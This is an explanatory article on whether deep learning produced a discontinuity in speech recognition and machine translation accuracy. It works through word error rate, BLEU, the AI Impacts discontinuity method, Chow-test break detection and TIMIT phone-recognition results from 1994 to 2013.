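# Deep learning in speech recognition and machine translation, measured against earlier error trends

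## The two changes of method and how their results are scored

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written words, and machine translation converts text from one language into another. Researchers have worked on both since the 1950s. By the 2000s, the leading systems in both fields were statistical. Engineers used large collections of transcribed speech or translated text to estimate how likely each sound, word or phrase was, and a program searched for the most likely output. Between 2009 and 2012, speech researchers rebuilt one part of these systems with deep neural networks. Around 2016, the large translation services began to replace their entire statistical systems with neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units with weighted connections between them, and training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match known examples.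 A deep network has several layers between its input and its output.

### What Microsoft and Google announced

On 8 November 2012, Microsoft's chief research officer, Rick Rashid, wrote in *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology* that deep networks had cut word errors by over 30%, from one word in four or five to one in seven or eight. He called this "the most dramatic change in accuracy since the introduction of hidden Markov modeling", the statistical method that recognisers of the time used. He dated its introduction to 1979.

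Frank Seide, a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, had already made a narrower claim. *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011) quotes him as saying that "very few individual technologies in speech recognition" had brought improvements that large. He was speaking of one experiment, presented that August in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011), in which the share of words wrong on recorded telephone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Two years later, *Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Speech Research at Microsoft* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2013), which Seide co-wrote, described a sharp fall from 23% to as low as 13% on Switchboard, a collection of recorded US telephone conversations.

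Seide compared the gain from one technique with the gains from other single techniques, so his statement leaves open whether many small techniques, added together over a few years, had ever yielded as much. Rashid's statement covers everything that happened to accuracy after 1979, which makes it a far stronger claim and harder to check. The starting date is also uncertain. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, agree that the training method for hidden Markov models was the biggest single advance in the field, but place it nearly four decades before 2012. Reddy, James Baker and Xuedong Huang, in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, write that the change was just beginning in 1976. The Switchboard test did not exist in the 1970s, so there are no scores on it from Rashid's starting point.

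The translation claims came four years later, on 15 November 2016, when Google's *Found in translation* announced that eight language pairs in Google Translate had moved to neural translation and that the service was gaining "more in a single leap" than in the previous ten years combined. Barak Turovsky, the product lead for Translate, wrote the post, as Eadicicco reported in *Why Google's Translation App Is About to Get Much Better* (2016). Translate had launched in 2006, so the ten years covered its whole existence. A month later, *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a long article in the New York Times Magazine, described "overnight improvements roughly equal to the total gains" of the old system since its launch, a slightly weaker claim than Google's "more". The basis was human ratings on a scale from zero to six, on which the neural system gained 0.4 on average. Both statements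 compare Google with its own earlier product, and a company's product can lag behind the best published research or be ahead of it.

All of these claims depend on how quickly results had been improving beforehand, and the people involved gave different accounts of that. Li Deng, who led much of Microsoft's work on deep networks, told a summer school that the field had sat for many years in a "local optimum", a position from which no small change brings an improvement (slides for Deng (2013), in *Deep Speech Recognition*). Rashid wrote in his post that speech systems had been getting "better and better" over 30 years. For translation, Lewis-Kraus reports that gains in quality had slowed considerably in the four years before the switch. If earlier progress was slower, a given gain is equivalent to more years of it, so a stagnant decade would make the announcements easier to justify without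 making the gain any larger.

In November 2012 the linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Speech-to-speech translation*, called the demonstration Rashid was describing "less of a breakthrough than an evolutionary step". The demonstration had combined a speech recogniser, a translation program and a speech synthesiser to turn Rashid's English into spoken Chinese, and Liberman argued that all three had been improving gradually since the 1980s. He thought the gain from deep networks was big for a field in which a new algorithm often adds a few tenths of a percent and two percent is cause for celebration, but he questioned whether such a gain amounted to a break with the past.

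### How a recogniser turns audio into words

The older recogniser, the GMM-HMM, combines a hidden Markov model (HMM) with Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) and works in five steps. The figures below come from Hinton and colleagues' description of the conventional system that Seide's team used as a baseline. General details come from Reddy.

1. The program takes a window of about 25 milliseconds of sound every 10 milliseconds, so that the windows overlap, and reduces each one to a short list of numbers describing how much energy lies at which frequencies. In Seide's comparison system the list had 39 numbers. One such list is a frame.
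2. A pronouncing dictionary spells each word as a string of phones, the single sounds of speech. The hidden Markov model represents each phone as a chain of three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. With each new frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, which lets one chain fit both a hurried vowel and a drawn-out one. Neighbouring sounds colour each other, so the system keeps a separate chain for each phone between each pair of neighbours, then pools states that sound alike. The comparison system had 9,304 pooled states, which Microsoft's researchers called senones.
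3. For every state, a Gaussian mixture gives a score for how well the current frame fits it. The mixture is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, 40 per state in this case.
4. A language model gives the probability of each word after the two words before it, from counts in large bodies of text.
5. A search program looks for the word sequence with the best combined score. In symbols, for a sequence of frames X it seeks the words W that maximise p(X | W) × P(W), where the first factor comes from steps 2 and 3 and the second from step 4.

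The deep network took over step 3 and nothing else. In the resulting DNN-HMM, a single network receives a frame together with its neighbours (11 frames in Microsoft's voice-search system) and gives a probability for every state at once. The search needs the reverse quantity, the probability of the sound given the state. Dividing the network's output by how often each state occurs in the training data supplies it, up to a factor that is the same for all states and so does not affect which words win:

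p(frame | state) ∝ p(state | frame) / p(state)

The hybrid kept the dictionary, the chains of states, the language model and the search. Reddy counts this as the hybrid's advantage, since decades of earlier engineering carried over. Training the network still required a finished GMM-HMM, which was run over the training recordings to label each 10-millisecond frame with a state. The network then learned from those labels. Microsoft's researchers found that the more accurate the GMM-HMM was, the more accurate the network trained on its labels became.

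Hinton and colleagues give two reasons why replacing Gaussian mixtures with a neural network should help. First, forty curves for each of 9,304 states makes about 372,000 curves, and each is fitted to only a small part of the data, whereas nearly all the data affect each weight in a network. Second, the usual Gaussian mixtures work best when the numbers in a frame are roughly independent of one another, so they gain little from being given several neighbouring frames together.

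Researchers had already used networks with a single hidden layer in the same role around 1990, with some success, but the benefit was too small to displace Gaussian mixtures, which then improved further. Dong Yu, Seide's co-author, told Chang that the early networks fell behind once there were new ways to train the mixtures directly to reduce errors. By 2010, computers were faster, especially graphics processors, there was more transcribed speech, and the networks were deeper. Microsoft also trained them to recognise thousands of senones, whereas earlier deep networks had recognised a few dozen phones. Deng dates the proof of concept on phones to 2009, success in voice search to August 2010, and success on Switchboard to March 2011.

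### How the two kinds of translation system work

Phrase-based translation begins with a large collection of sentences and their human translations. A program works out which words in each pair of sentences correspond, then extracts every short run of words that lines up with a run in the other language and counts how often each pairing occurs. If "maison bleue" appears 20 times in the French sentences and lines up with "blue house" 15 of those times, the pairing goes into a table with a probability of 15/20, or 0.75. To translate a new sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, takes candidate translations for each from the table, tries different orders, and searches for the combination with the best total score.

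Lewis-Kraus attributes the often jumbled output of the old Google Translate to the system retaining nothing about one phrase when it reached the next, which slightly overstates the problem. Phrase-based systems normally include a language model for the target language, of the same kind as in step 4 of the speech recogniser, which scores runs of words across the joins between phrases. But it covers only a few words at a time, so it cannot take account of a subject fifteen words before its verb.

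Neural machine translation has no phrase table, no separate language model and no separate component for word order. The network turns each source word into a list of about a thousand numbers, positioned so that words with similar uses lie close together, and processes the whole sentence before it produces anything. It then writes the translation one word at a time. Each new word depends on the full source sentence x and on the words already written, so that the probability of a translation y₁, y₂, y₃ … is a product:

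P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Training adjusts all the weights together to make the human translations in the collection as probable as possible. At the launch, Google's chief executive showed a line of Borges translated by both systems. The old system's translation began "One is not what is for what he writes", and the neural system's began "You are not what you write". The example illustrates the difference, but it can't be used to measure it because the company chose it.

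This difference between the two fields affects how researchers can test the claims. In speech recognition, a laboratory can change only the part that scores the frames. This allows a matched comparison, in which the old and new methods share the same training data and other processing steps. In translation, a laboratory can keep little more than the training texts and the test the same, so a gain must be attributed to the whole system, including every engineering decision that went into it.

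### Scoring speech: word and phone error rates

The standard measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program aligns the recogniser's output with a careful human transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), and divides the total of these errors by N, the number of words spoken.

WER = (S + D + I) / N

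Suppose a speaker says "she said the train to Boston leaves at nine tonight", which is ten words, and the recogniser writes "she said that the train to Austin leaves nine tonight". It has inserted "that", substituted "Austin" for "Boston" and deleted "at". Three errors over ten words make a WER of 30%. All three errors count equally, although only the substitution gives the wrong destination. Because inserted words add to the error count but not to N, WER can exceed 100%.

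The phone error rate (PER) is calculated the same way as WER, but over single sounds instead of words. In a common American pronunciation, "Boston" has six phones and "Austin" has the last five of them, so transcribing "Boston" as "Austin" is one deletion in six, which gives a PER of about 17% on that word and a WER of 100%. PER measures how well a system recognizes sounds with little help from a dictionary or from knowledge of which words tend to follow which. An improvement in PER may not carry over fully to WER, because the language model may already have been correcting many of the phone errors.

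Much of the confusion over how large the speech gains were comes from two ways of stating them. The error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, which is 8.9 percentage points, or 89 fewer errors per thousand words. Seide and colleagues report this as a 33% relative improvement, because 8.9 is about a third of the original 27.4. It would be equally accurate to say that word accuracy rose from 72.6% to 81.5%, a relative improvement of 12%.

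The starting error rate matters as well. The fall from 23% to 13% that Deng and colleagues reported in 2013 is only slightly larger in points than the fall of 8.9, but it removes 43% of the errors. Rashid's "one word in 7 or 8" is between 12.5% and 14.3%. That is well below the 18.5% of 2011 and close to the 13% of 2013, so his figure probably reflects more than a year of further work as well as the original swap. He also gave the older error rate as 20–25% "on arbitrary speech", without naming a test. Error rates mean little without a named test, because a system that gets one word in twenty wrong on dictated news may get one in four wrong on a telephone call between friends. As Reddy notes, researchers moved on to harder tasks as their scores improved, so a graph that joined the results from different tasks would hide steady progress.

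### Scoring translation: BLEU

A transcript can be marked right or wrong word by word, but a sentence usually has many good translations, which makes translation harder to score automatically. The usual automatic score, BLEU, dates from 2002 and measures how many short runs of words a machine translation shares with a human reference translation.

The first is clipped precision. The scoring program calculates what fraction of the word sequences in the machine's output also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. Each sequence counts as a match only as many times as the reference contains it. Without this limit, an output of "the" repeated ten times would get a perfect single-word score against any reference containing "the". With clipping, it scores 2/10 if the reference contains "the" twice.

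The program then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions p₁ to p₄, which is the fourth root of their product. One very low fraction lowers this mean much more than it would lower an ordinary average. Finally, the program applies a brevity penalty, BP, which stops a system from scoring well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct. BP is 1 if the output length c is at least the reference length r, and e^(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter.

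BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A ten-word reference might read "the minister said that the talks would resume on Monday". One system writes "the minister said the talks would resume Monday", which is acceptable in American newspaper style. Another writes "the minister said that the talks would not resume on Monday", which reverses the meaning.

| | "… said the talks would resume Monday" | "… said that the talks would not resume on Monday" |
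|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 8 of 8 | 10 of 11 |
| Two-word runs | 5 of 7 | 8 of 10 |
| Three-word runs | 3 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
| Four-word runs | 1 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Geometric mean | 0.517 | 0.702 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.779 | 1 |
| BLEU | 40.3 | 70.2 |

The faithful translation scores 40 and the false one 70. In practice, researchers add up the counts over a test set of hundreds or thousands of sentences before calculating the fractions, and many such chance errors cancel out. BLEU is much more useful for ranking two systems on a whole test set than for judging a single sentence.

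The example also shows why BLEU has no natural point of zero error. A score of 100 requires the machine to reproduce the reference translator's wording, which a second professional translator would not do either. The gap between a score and 100 therefore includes both real mistakes and harmless differences of phrasing, in unknown proportions, so a rise from 30 to 37 cannot be read as removing 10% of the errors, or any other percentage. How much a seven-point gain means depends on the language pair, the number of reference translations and what people in the field are used to. By Lewis-Kraus's account, people at Google considered a gain of one point very good and two outstanding, which is why a gain of seven in the first English–French trial caused a stir. Those expectations also roughly indicate how fast the older systems had been improving.

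### Break, faster pace or continuation

The announcements of 2012 and 2016 are compatible with three different histories. Each would look different on a graph of the best error rate on one test, year by year, with a line through the points before deep learning. If there was an abrupt break, the first neural result lies far below the line, at a level the older methods would have needed many more years to reach. The research group AI Impacts sets its threshold at ten years. If progress sped up without an abrupt break, no single result lies far off the line, but the points after the change fall more steeply than the points before it. If the earlier trend continued, the later points stay close to the line, and deep networks supplied the yearly improvement that had previously come from better-trained Gaussian mixtures or larger phrase tables.

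A large gain in a matched comparison is consistent with all three histories. Seide's team cut the errors of its chosen baseline by a third, but if other laboratories had already reached similar scores by other means, the best result would hardly have improved that year. Telling the three histories apart requires dated scores on a fixed test from well before the change, and neither Rashid's post nor Google's contained any.

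## How to test whether a trend was broken

Judging whether a result came ahead of its time requires an estimate of when it would otherwise have arrived. Between 2015 and 2019, AI Impacts developed a way to make that estimate while collecting historical cases of sudden technological progress that might help people forecast AI. The cases range from Egyptian pyramids to chess programs. Researchers can do the arithmetic by hand on speech and translation scores, but the results depend heavily on a few choices they make before they start.

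### The AI Impacts procedure

The steps come from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

1. Choose a metric and collect the best value known at each date.
2. Choose the stretch of earlier years that best represents the trend, and decide whether the metric was changing by a fixed amount each year (linear) or by a fixed percentage (exponential). The past rate is the average yearly change between the first and last points of that stretch. AI Impacts does not fit a line through the points in between.
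3. Divide the new gain by the past rate, which converts it into years of prior progress.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed since the previous data point. The remainder is the size of the discontinuity.
5. Report a remainder of at least ten years as a substantial discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred as a large one.

AI Impacts gives an example. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and it took five:

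200 / 2 − 5 = 95 years

Under step 4, if a metric does not improve for a century and then makes all the progress expected of that century at once, AI Impacts does not count a discontinuity, because the new result is where the old trend would have put it by then. This matters a great deal for speech and translation. Suppose the best error rate on some test fell from 40% in 1990 to 30% in 2000, stayed there for ten years, and dropped to 20% in 2010. The last drop equals ten years of progress at the old rate and came after ten years, so the discontinuity is zero. People who had worked through the flat decade would still remember 2010 as a sudden breakthrough, and they would be right that the error rate fell ten percentage points that year.

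The result depends on keeping flat years out of the rate. If a researcher adds a 2009 system that also scored 30%, the average improvement since 1990 becomes ten points in 19 years, or 0.53 points a year. The same drop now equals 19 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year since the last data point leaves a discontinuity of 18 years. To apply the stall rule consistently, the researcher has to count elapsed time from the last real improvement. Deng's "local optimum" in speech and the four slow years that Lewis-Kraus reported at Google are both claims that progress had stalled, so the choice of counting method could decide whether the trend was broken.

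Some discontinuities reflect poor data more than sudden progress. When earlier results are sparse or erratic, almost any new point will miss the line through them. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher judge whether each case was a clear departure from an established trend, and called those that were "robust". Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) lists 88 substantial discontinuities in 38 trends, but only 20 of the discontinuities were robust. Although the group had picked those trends because someone suspected a jump in them, 18 of the 38 had no discontinuity of ten years or more.

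### Three choices that change the answer

Suppose the best published word error rate on a hypothetical test was 60% in 2000, 42% in 2006 and 40% in 2010. In 2011 a laboratory reaches 20% with a neural network. The laboratory also trains an older kind of recogniser on the same data, which scores 46%.

Measured from the 2010 record on a linear scale, with the rate taken from 2000 onwards, the past rate is two points a year. The gain of 20 points is worth ten years, one year has passed, and the discontinuity is nine years, just under the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage reductions count as equal progress, and the calculation becomes

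ln(40/20) / [ln(60/40) / 10] − 1 ≈ 16 years

which is comfortably over it. The table repeats the calculation for the other combinations.

| Gain measured from | Years that set the rate | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2010 record, 40% | 2000–2010 | 9 years | 16 years |
| The 2010 record, 40% | 2006–2010 | 39 years | 56 years |
| The laboratory's own baseline, 46% | 2000–2010 | 13 years | 21 years |
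| The laboratory's own baseline, 46% | 2006–2010 | 52 years | 68 years |

The bottom two rows include no subtraction for elapsed time because the laboratory ran both systems in the same year. The answers range from 9 to 68 years, even though they all use the same new result on the same test and the arithmetic is correct in each.

The logarithmic scale is usually easier to defend for error rates. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* explains that going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than halving an error rate of 2%, although both are changes of one point. Speech researchers already follow this logic when they quote relative reductions. BLEU has no point of zero error, and therefore no remaining error to take a logarithm of, so plain BLEU points are its natural unit.

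The shape of the curve can matter even more than it does in the table. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

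The choice of years had the largest effect in the invented example, and it is also the hardest to settle by rule. The years 2006 to 2010 may have been a real slowdown or an ordinary lull. AI Impacts leaves the choice to the researcher's judgement, guided by a few rules of thumb. For instance, when progress speeds up, the group treats the faster pace as the new trend only after two surprising points in a row.

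The record comparison and the matched comparison serve different purposes. The AI Impacts procedure tracks the best result known at each date, so only the record comparison belongs in it. The matched comparison uses the laboratory's own 46% baseline, which was six points worse than somebody else's earlier result, so it overstates the jump. It is still the better evidence that the neural network itself produced the gain.

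### AlexNet and the problem of short series

The best-known result of the deep learning revival came in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. A deep network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other entry since the contest began in 2010 had got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts calculated a jump of three years on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal, all below the ten-year threshold.

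That finding is weak evidence of continuity, because there were only two years of earlier contest data. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points, the fewest that can give a rate of progress. A line always fits two points perfectly, so we can't tell whether the improvement from 2010 to 2011 was typical. On the raw error rate, AlexNet's gain equaled about four years of progress at the earlier rate and took one year. If the 2011 improvement had been a third as large, the same gain would have equaled about twelve years of progress and counted as an 11-year discontinuity. The contest data therefore can't rule out either continuity or a discontinuity, and the same will be true of any speech or translation test that began shortly before neural networks arrived.

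### Fitting lines before and after a date

Statisticians have another approach, which uses all the points and does not rest on one new result. They fit a single straight line to the whole series, then fit two separate lines, one to the points before a candidate date and one to the points after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. The Chow test answers it with a ratio. If S₁ is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the single line, S₂ the same sum for the two lines, and n the number of points, then

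F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

A large F means the second line improves the fit enough to justify including it. When nobody knows the date in advance, researchers calculate F at every possible date and take the largest value. This Chow scan needs a higher threshold than a test at one date, because the largest of many F values will often be high by chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran such a scan on a benchmark of how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments. Their main score, the compute multiplier, is the computing time a human expert needs to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needs. They plotted its logarithm against release date for 17 leading models, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, and tested for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. F peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2.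 Two lines explained 0.96 of the variation (R²), compared with 0.82 for one line, and the score's doubling time fell from 14.0 months before that date to 3.0 months after it. They then generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and scanned each one the same way. Fewer than one in a thousand gave so large a peak.

The same runs also gave a second score, which measures the quality of each model's final result regardless of how much computing it used. The F for this score peaked on the same date, but at only 7.2, which about 12% of the break-free series would reach. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore kept a single trend for it, doubling every 14.6 months. Both measures are reasonable, so whether progress broke in December 2025 depends on which one is preferred.

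A scan can find a clear break at a date when nothing happened. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that if a trend curves smoothly upwards, a test for a break will find and date one, given enough data. This happens because two straight lines fit a curve better than one does. Jaffe and Sherburn report that their points lay above the single line at both ends and below it in the middle, and a smooth curve would leave the same pattern. Their date is also uncertain. When they resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell on 11 December in only 48% of the samples, and mostly on nearby releases in the rest. Vera-Valdés prefers to add a curved term to the line and test whether the term is needed, which detects acceleration without having to date it.

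In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a cruder rule on a broader measure. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of AI capability, used a program to find the best breakpoint in the scores of leading models, and counted an acceleration only if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. The best breakpoint was April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, a factor of 1.95 and just short of the threshold. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7. On artificial data containing no acceleration, the rule falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The near miss is therefore weak evidence by itself, and Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* offers some support from another measure, reporting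 a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the length of the tasks that AI models can complete.

Proposed safety rules now depend on this kind of calculation. For AI that speeds up AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) suggests a common threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. It fixes the years used to calculate the trend, because a baseline that kept including recent results would rise with every acceleration, which might then go undetected. Applied to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, the rule gives 43.6 points a year against a baseline of 16.4, a factor of 2.66, so the model did not cross the threshold. Such ratios can be unstable near the end of a series. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong article, Anthropic got a factor of 1.86 with the breakpoint at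 its Opus 4.5 model and 4.28 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later.

All these methods need more data points than most speech or translation benchmarks provide. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026), a software framework, requires at least 20 observations for a Chow test, more than Jaffe and Sherburn had. A benchmark with one new record a year would take two decades to produce that many.

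### A jump in level and a change of slope

The AI Impacts procedure is designed to find abrupt breaks in a trend, and it can entirely miss a faster pace of progress. Suppose the error rate on a test has been falling by one percentage point a year and is 30% in 2010. If it drops to 18% in 2011 and then resumes falling by one point a year, the field has made twelve years of progress in one year. It stays eleven years ahead of its old trend, although its rate of progress after the jump is the same as before.

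Now suppose that errors fall by three points every year after 2010. Each year then brings three years of progress at the old rate, so each result adds at most two years to the field's lead, well below the threshold. By 2016 the error rate is 12%, where the old trend would have given 24%, and the field is twelve years ahead. The change of slope has produced a larger lead than the jump did, with no discontinuity in any year.

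Progress can speed up sharply without a large jump from the earlier trend. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the yearly gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 miles per hour to 164, yet AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of earlier progress when it fitted a single linear trend to all the records. When it split the history into several trends, it found four such jumps, the largest equal to 25 years. Jumps and changes of slope also occur together. A ceramic superconductor of 1987 was 140 years ahead of the earlier trend in working temperature, and yearly gains afterwards were about fourteen times what they had been. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in speech accuracy would be some reason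 to expect faster progress afterwards, though only later scores could confirm it.

A high F in the Chow scan may reflect a jump, a bend or both, because the scan's two lines do not have to meet. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also fitted a single line that can bend at the break but not jump. The doubling time after the break was 2.5 months, compared with 2.7 months in the equivalent run with separate lines, so the faster pace in their data does not depend on a jump.

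A single new score can show a jump, but it takes several years of results to measure the pace of progress. Rashid made his claim in November 2012, only 15 months after Seide's team presented its Switchboard result, so the scores available to him could have shown a jump but not whether the pace had changed.

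## Recognising speech sounds on the TIMIT test, 1994–2013

TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and MIT, was the first speech test on which deep networks did well, and by then it had twenty years of published scores. In its recordings, 630 Americans from eight dialect regions each read ten sentences into a close microphone. The recordings last only 5.4 hours, but people labelled every phone by hand. Two of the ten sentences were the same for every speaker, and researchers normally leave them out because they could bias the results. That leaves 3,696 sentences from 462 speakers for training. The standard core test has 192 sentences from 24 other speakers, two men and one woman from each region.

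The recogniser outputs a string of phones and is scored by its phone error rate (PER). The hand labels distinguish 61 sounds, which researchers merge into 39 before scoring, so a recogniser is not penalised for writing the "m" of "mom" for the last sound of "bottom". The task uses no pronouncing dictionary, and the language model often contains only the probabilities of one phone following another. Michálek and Vaněk (2018), in *A Survey of Recent DNN Architectures on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task*, point out that phone recognition is much more sensitive than large-vocabulary word recognition to how well a system scores the sound itself, the part that deep networks took over.

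### Eleven years at 24.4%

Hinton and colleagues list the main results on the core test by method, and these can be put in order by the dates of the papers they cite. The table gives the most important results and adds two from other papers, the 23.0% of 2009 and the 17.7% of 2013. All are speaker-independent, meaning that the recogniser does not adjust to the person speaking.

| Year | System | PER |
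|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Recurrent neural network | 26.1% |
| 1998 | GMM-HMM with Bayesian triphone models | 25.6% |
| 1998 | Several classifiers combined | 24.4% |
| 2007 | Hidden trajectory model | 24.8% |
| 2009 | First deep network | 23.0% |
| 2010 | Deep network with a new first layer | 20.5% |
| 2012 | Eight-layer deep network | 20.7% |
| 2013 | Deep recurrent network | 17.7% |

The best system of 1994 was already a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one frame to the next. *Phoneme Recognition from the TIMIT Database Using Recurrent Error Propagation Networks* described an earlier one with an error rate of 31.1%, so scores had been improving quickly until 1994.

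Error rates hardly moved after 1998. In *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC*, Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber (2008) reported an average error rate of 24.6% over ten runs of a single recurrent network. They found no statistically significant difference between this and the 24.4% of 1998, and presented the two results, together with that of a hidden trajectory model, as the best in the literature.

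The series may understate the decade's progress. In a footnote to *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton mention a 2006 system of combined neural networks with a PER of 21.48%, nearly three points below the supposed record. Its developers used the complete test set and a non-standard set of phones, so the score doesn't belong in the table.

### From eleven frames to 183 probabilities

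Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented their deep network at a workshop in 2009. For each frame it received 39 numbers: 12 describing the spectrum, one for energy, and the first and second rates of change of all 13. The network took in 11 neighbouring frames at once, or 429 numbers, and had to identify the middle one. Most versions had four or five hidden layers, typically with 2,048 units each. Every unit adds up its weighted inputs and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

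y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j)), where x_j = b_j + Σ_i y_i w_ij

Here y_i is the output of unit i in the layer below, w_ij the weight on its connection to unit j, and b_j a constant. The output layer has 183 units, one for each of three states of the 61 phones, and turns their totals into probabilities that sum to one:

p_j = e^(x_j) / Σ_k e^(x_k)

Before the search, a DNN-HMM normally divides the network's probability for each state by that state's frequency in the training data, which can change which state scores highest. Suppose that silence accounts for 20% of the training frames and the middle of a "th" for 0.5%. For one frame, the network gives silence a probability of 0.40 and "th" 0.05. After division, silence scores 2 and "th" scores 10, so the frame fits "th" five times better. Silence had the higher probability only because it is so common. Hinton and colleagues write that the division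 makes little difference on some tasks but can matter a great deal when one label dominates.

The best version had an error rate of 23.0%, 1.4 points below the 1998 record. Mohamed and colleagues chose this version by its score on the core test, whereas researchers usually choose on a separate development set, so the figure makes the method look slightly better than it was. Among the versions for which the paper prints both scores, the one that did best on the development set had an error rate of 23.5% on the core test. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (2013), Deng and Hinton, two leading advocates of the method, and Kingsbury of IBM recall the first results as only slightly better than those of the best earlier single system, the hidden trajectory model. The two systems made very different mistakes, which encouraged Microsoft's researchers to continue.

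### Pretraining, and how researchers came to do without it

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, works backwards from the errors at the output to calculate how to change each weight. In a network with many layers and random starting weights, the corrections can differ enormously in size from layer to layer. A large network can also learn accidental features of a small training set. To address these problems, the Toronto group trained the layers one at a time before showing the network any phone labels.

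1. The first layer learns to model the audio windows themselves. It is a restricted Boltzmann machine, in which every input unit v_i has a connection to every hidden unit h_j but units of the same kind have none to each other. In the simplest version, where all units are 0 or 1, each combination has an energy, and combinations with low energy are more probable:

   E(v, h) = −Σ_i a_i v_i − Σ_j b_j h_j − Σ_i,j v_i h_j w_ij

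2. The program computes the hidden units from a real window, reconstructs the window from them, and computes the hidden units again. It then changes each weight by a small multiple ε of the difference between two averages:

   Δw_ij = ε (⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_reconstruction)

This strengthens a connection if its two units are active together more often for real speech than for the reconstruction.
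3. The activity of the hidden units becomes the training data for a second layer, and each later layer is trained the same way on the layer below it.
4. The researchers add the output layer and train the whole network on the phone labels with backpropagation.

In *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*, Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012) credit the good results to training on the labels, many layers and pretraining. In Hinton and colleagues' figures, a six-layer network had a PER of 23.4% from random starting weights and 22.4% with pretraining. Even without pretraining, the network was one percentage point better than the 1998 record, so pretraining supplied roughly half of the gain over that record.

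Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury later concluded that pretraining is unnecessary when there is a very large amount of labelled speech. Its main effect in that case is to give the starting weights roughly the right size, and carefully chosen random weights do the same. TIMIT is too small for that argument to apply, but other techniques can replace pretraining there. Michálek and Vaněk trained seven-layer networks ten times each on identical data. The networks averaged 17.0% error with pretraining and the older S-shaped units. They averaged 16.9% without pretraining, using dropout, which switches off units at random during training, and units that output zero for any negative total. Since the units and the training method both changed, the comparison doesn't measure what pretraining had contributed in 2009, but it does show that deep networks no longer needed pretraining to reach that accuracy on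 TIMIT.

Other changes brought larger gains. The 39 numbers per frame were carried over from Gaussian mixture models. When the Toronto researchers gave their networks the energy in each frequency band more directly, the PER fell by 1.7 points, to 20.7%. Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues reached 20.5% in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2010), using a first layer that also models how the inputs vary together.

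Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, dropped the hidden Markov model. Their recurrent network processes the recording forwards and backwards, and outputs either a phone or a blank at each frame. Training adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the correct phones over the frames, so the frames don't need individual labels. A network with one hidden layer had a PER of 23.0%, and one with three layers and the same number of weights, about 3.8 million, had 18.6%. Graves and colleagues trained each network only once, but the 4.4-point gap is nearly twice the largest difference Michálek and Vaněk found between runs of the same network, 2.25 points. The best score, 17.7%, came from adding a second network that predicts each phone from the ones before it.

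### Two rates, two answers

Between 1994 and 1998 the record fell by 1.7 points in four years, or 0.425 points a year. At that rate the 1.4-point gain of 2009 is worth 3.3 years of progress, and it arrived 11 years after the previous record:

1.4 / 0.425 − 11 ≈ −8 years

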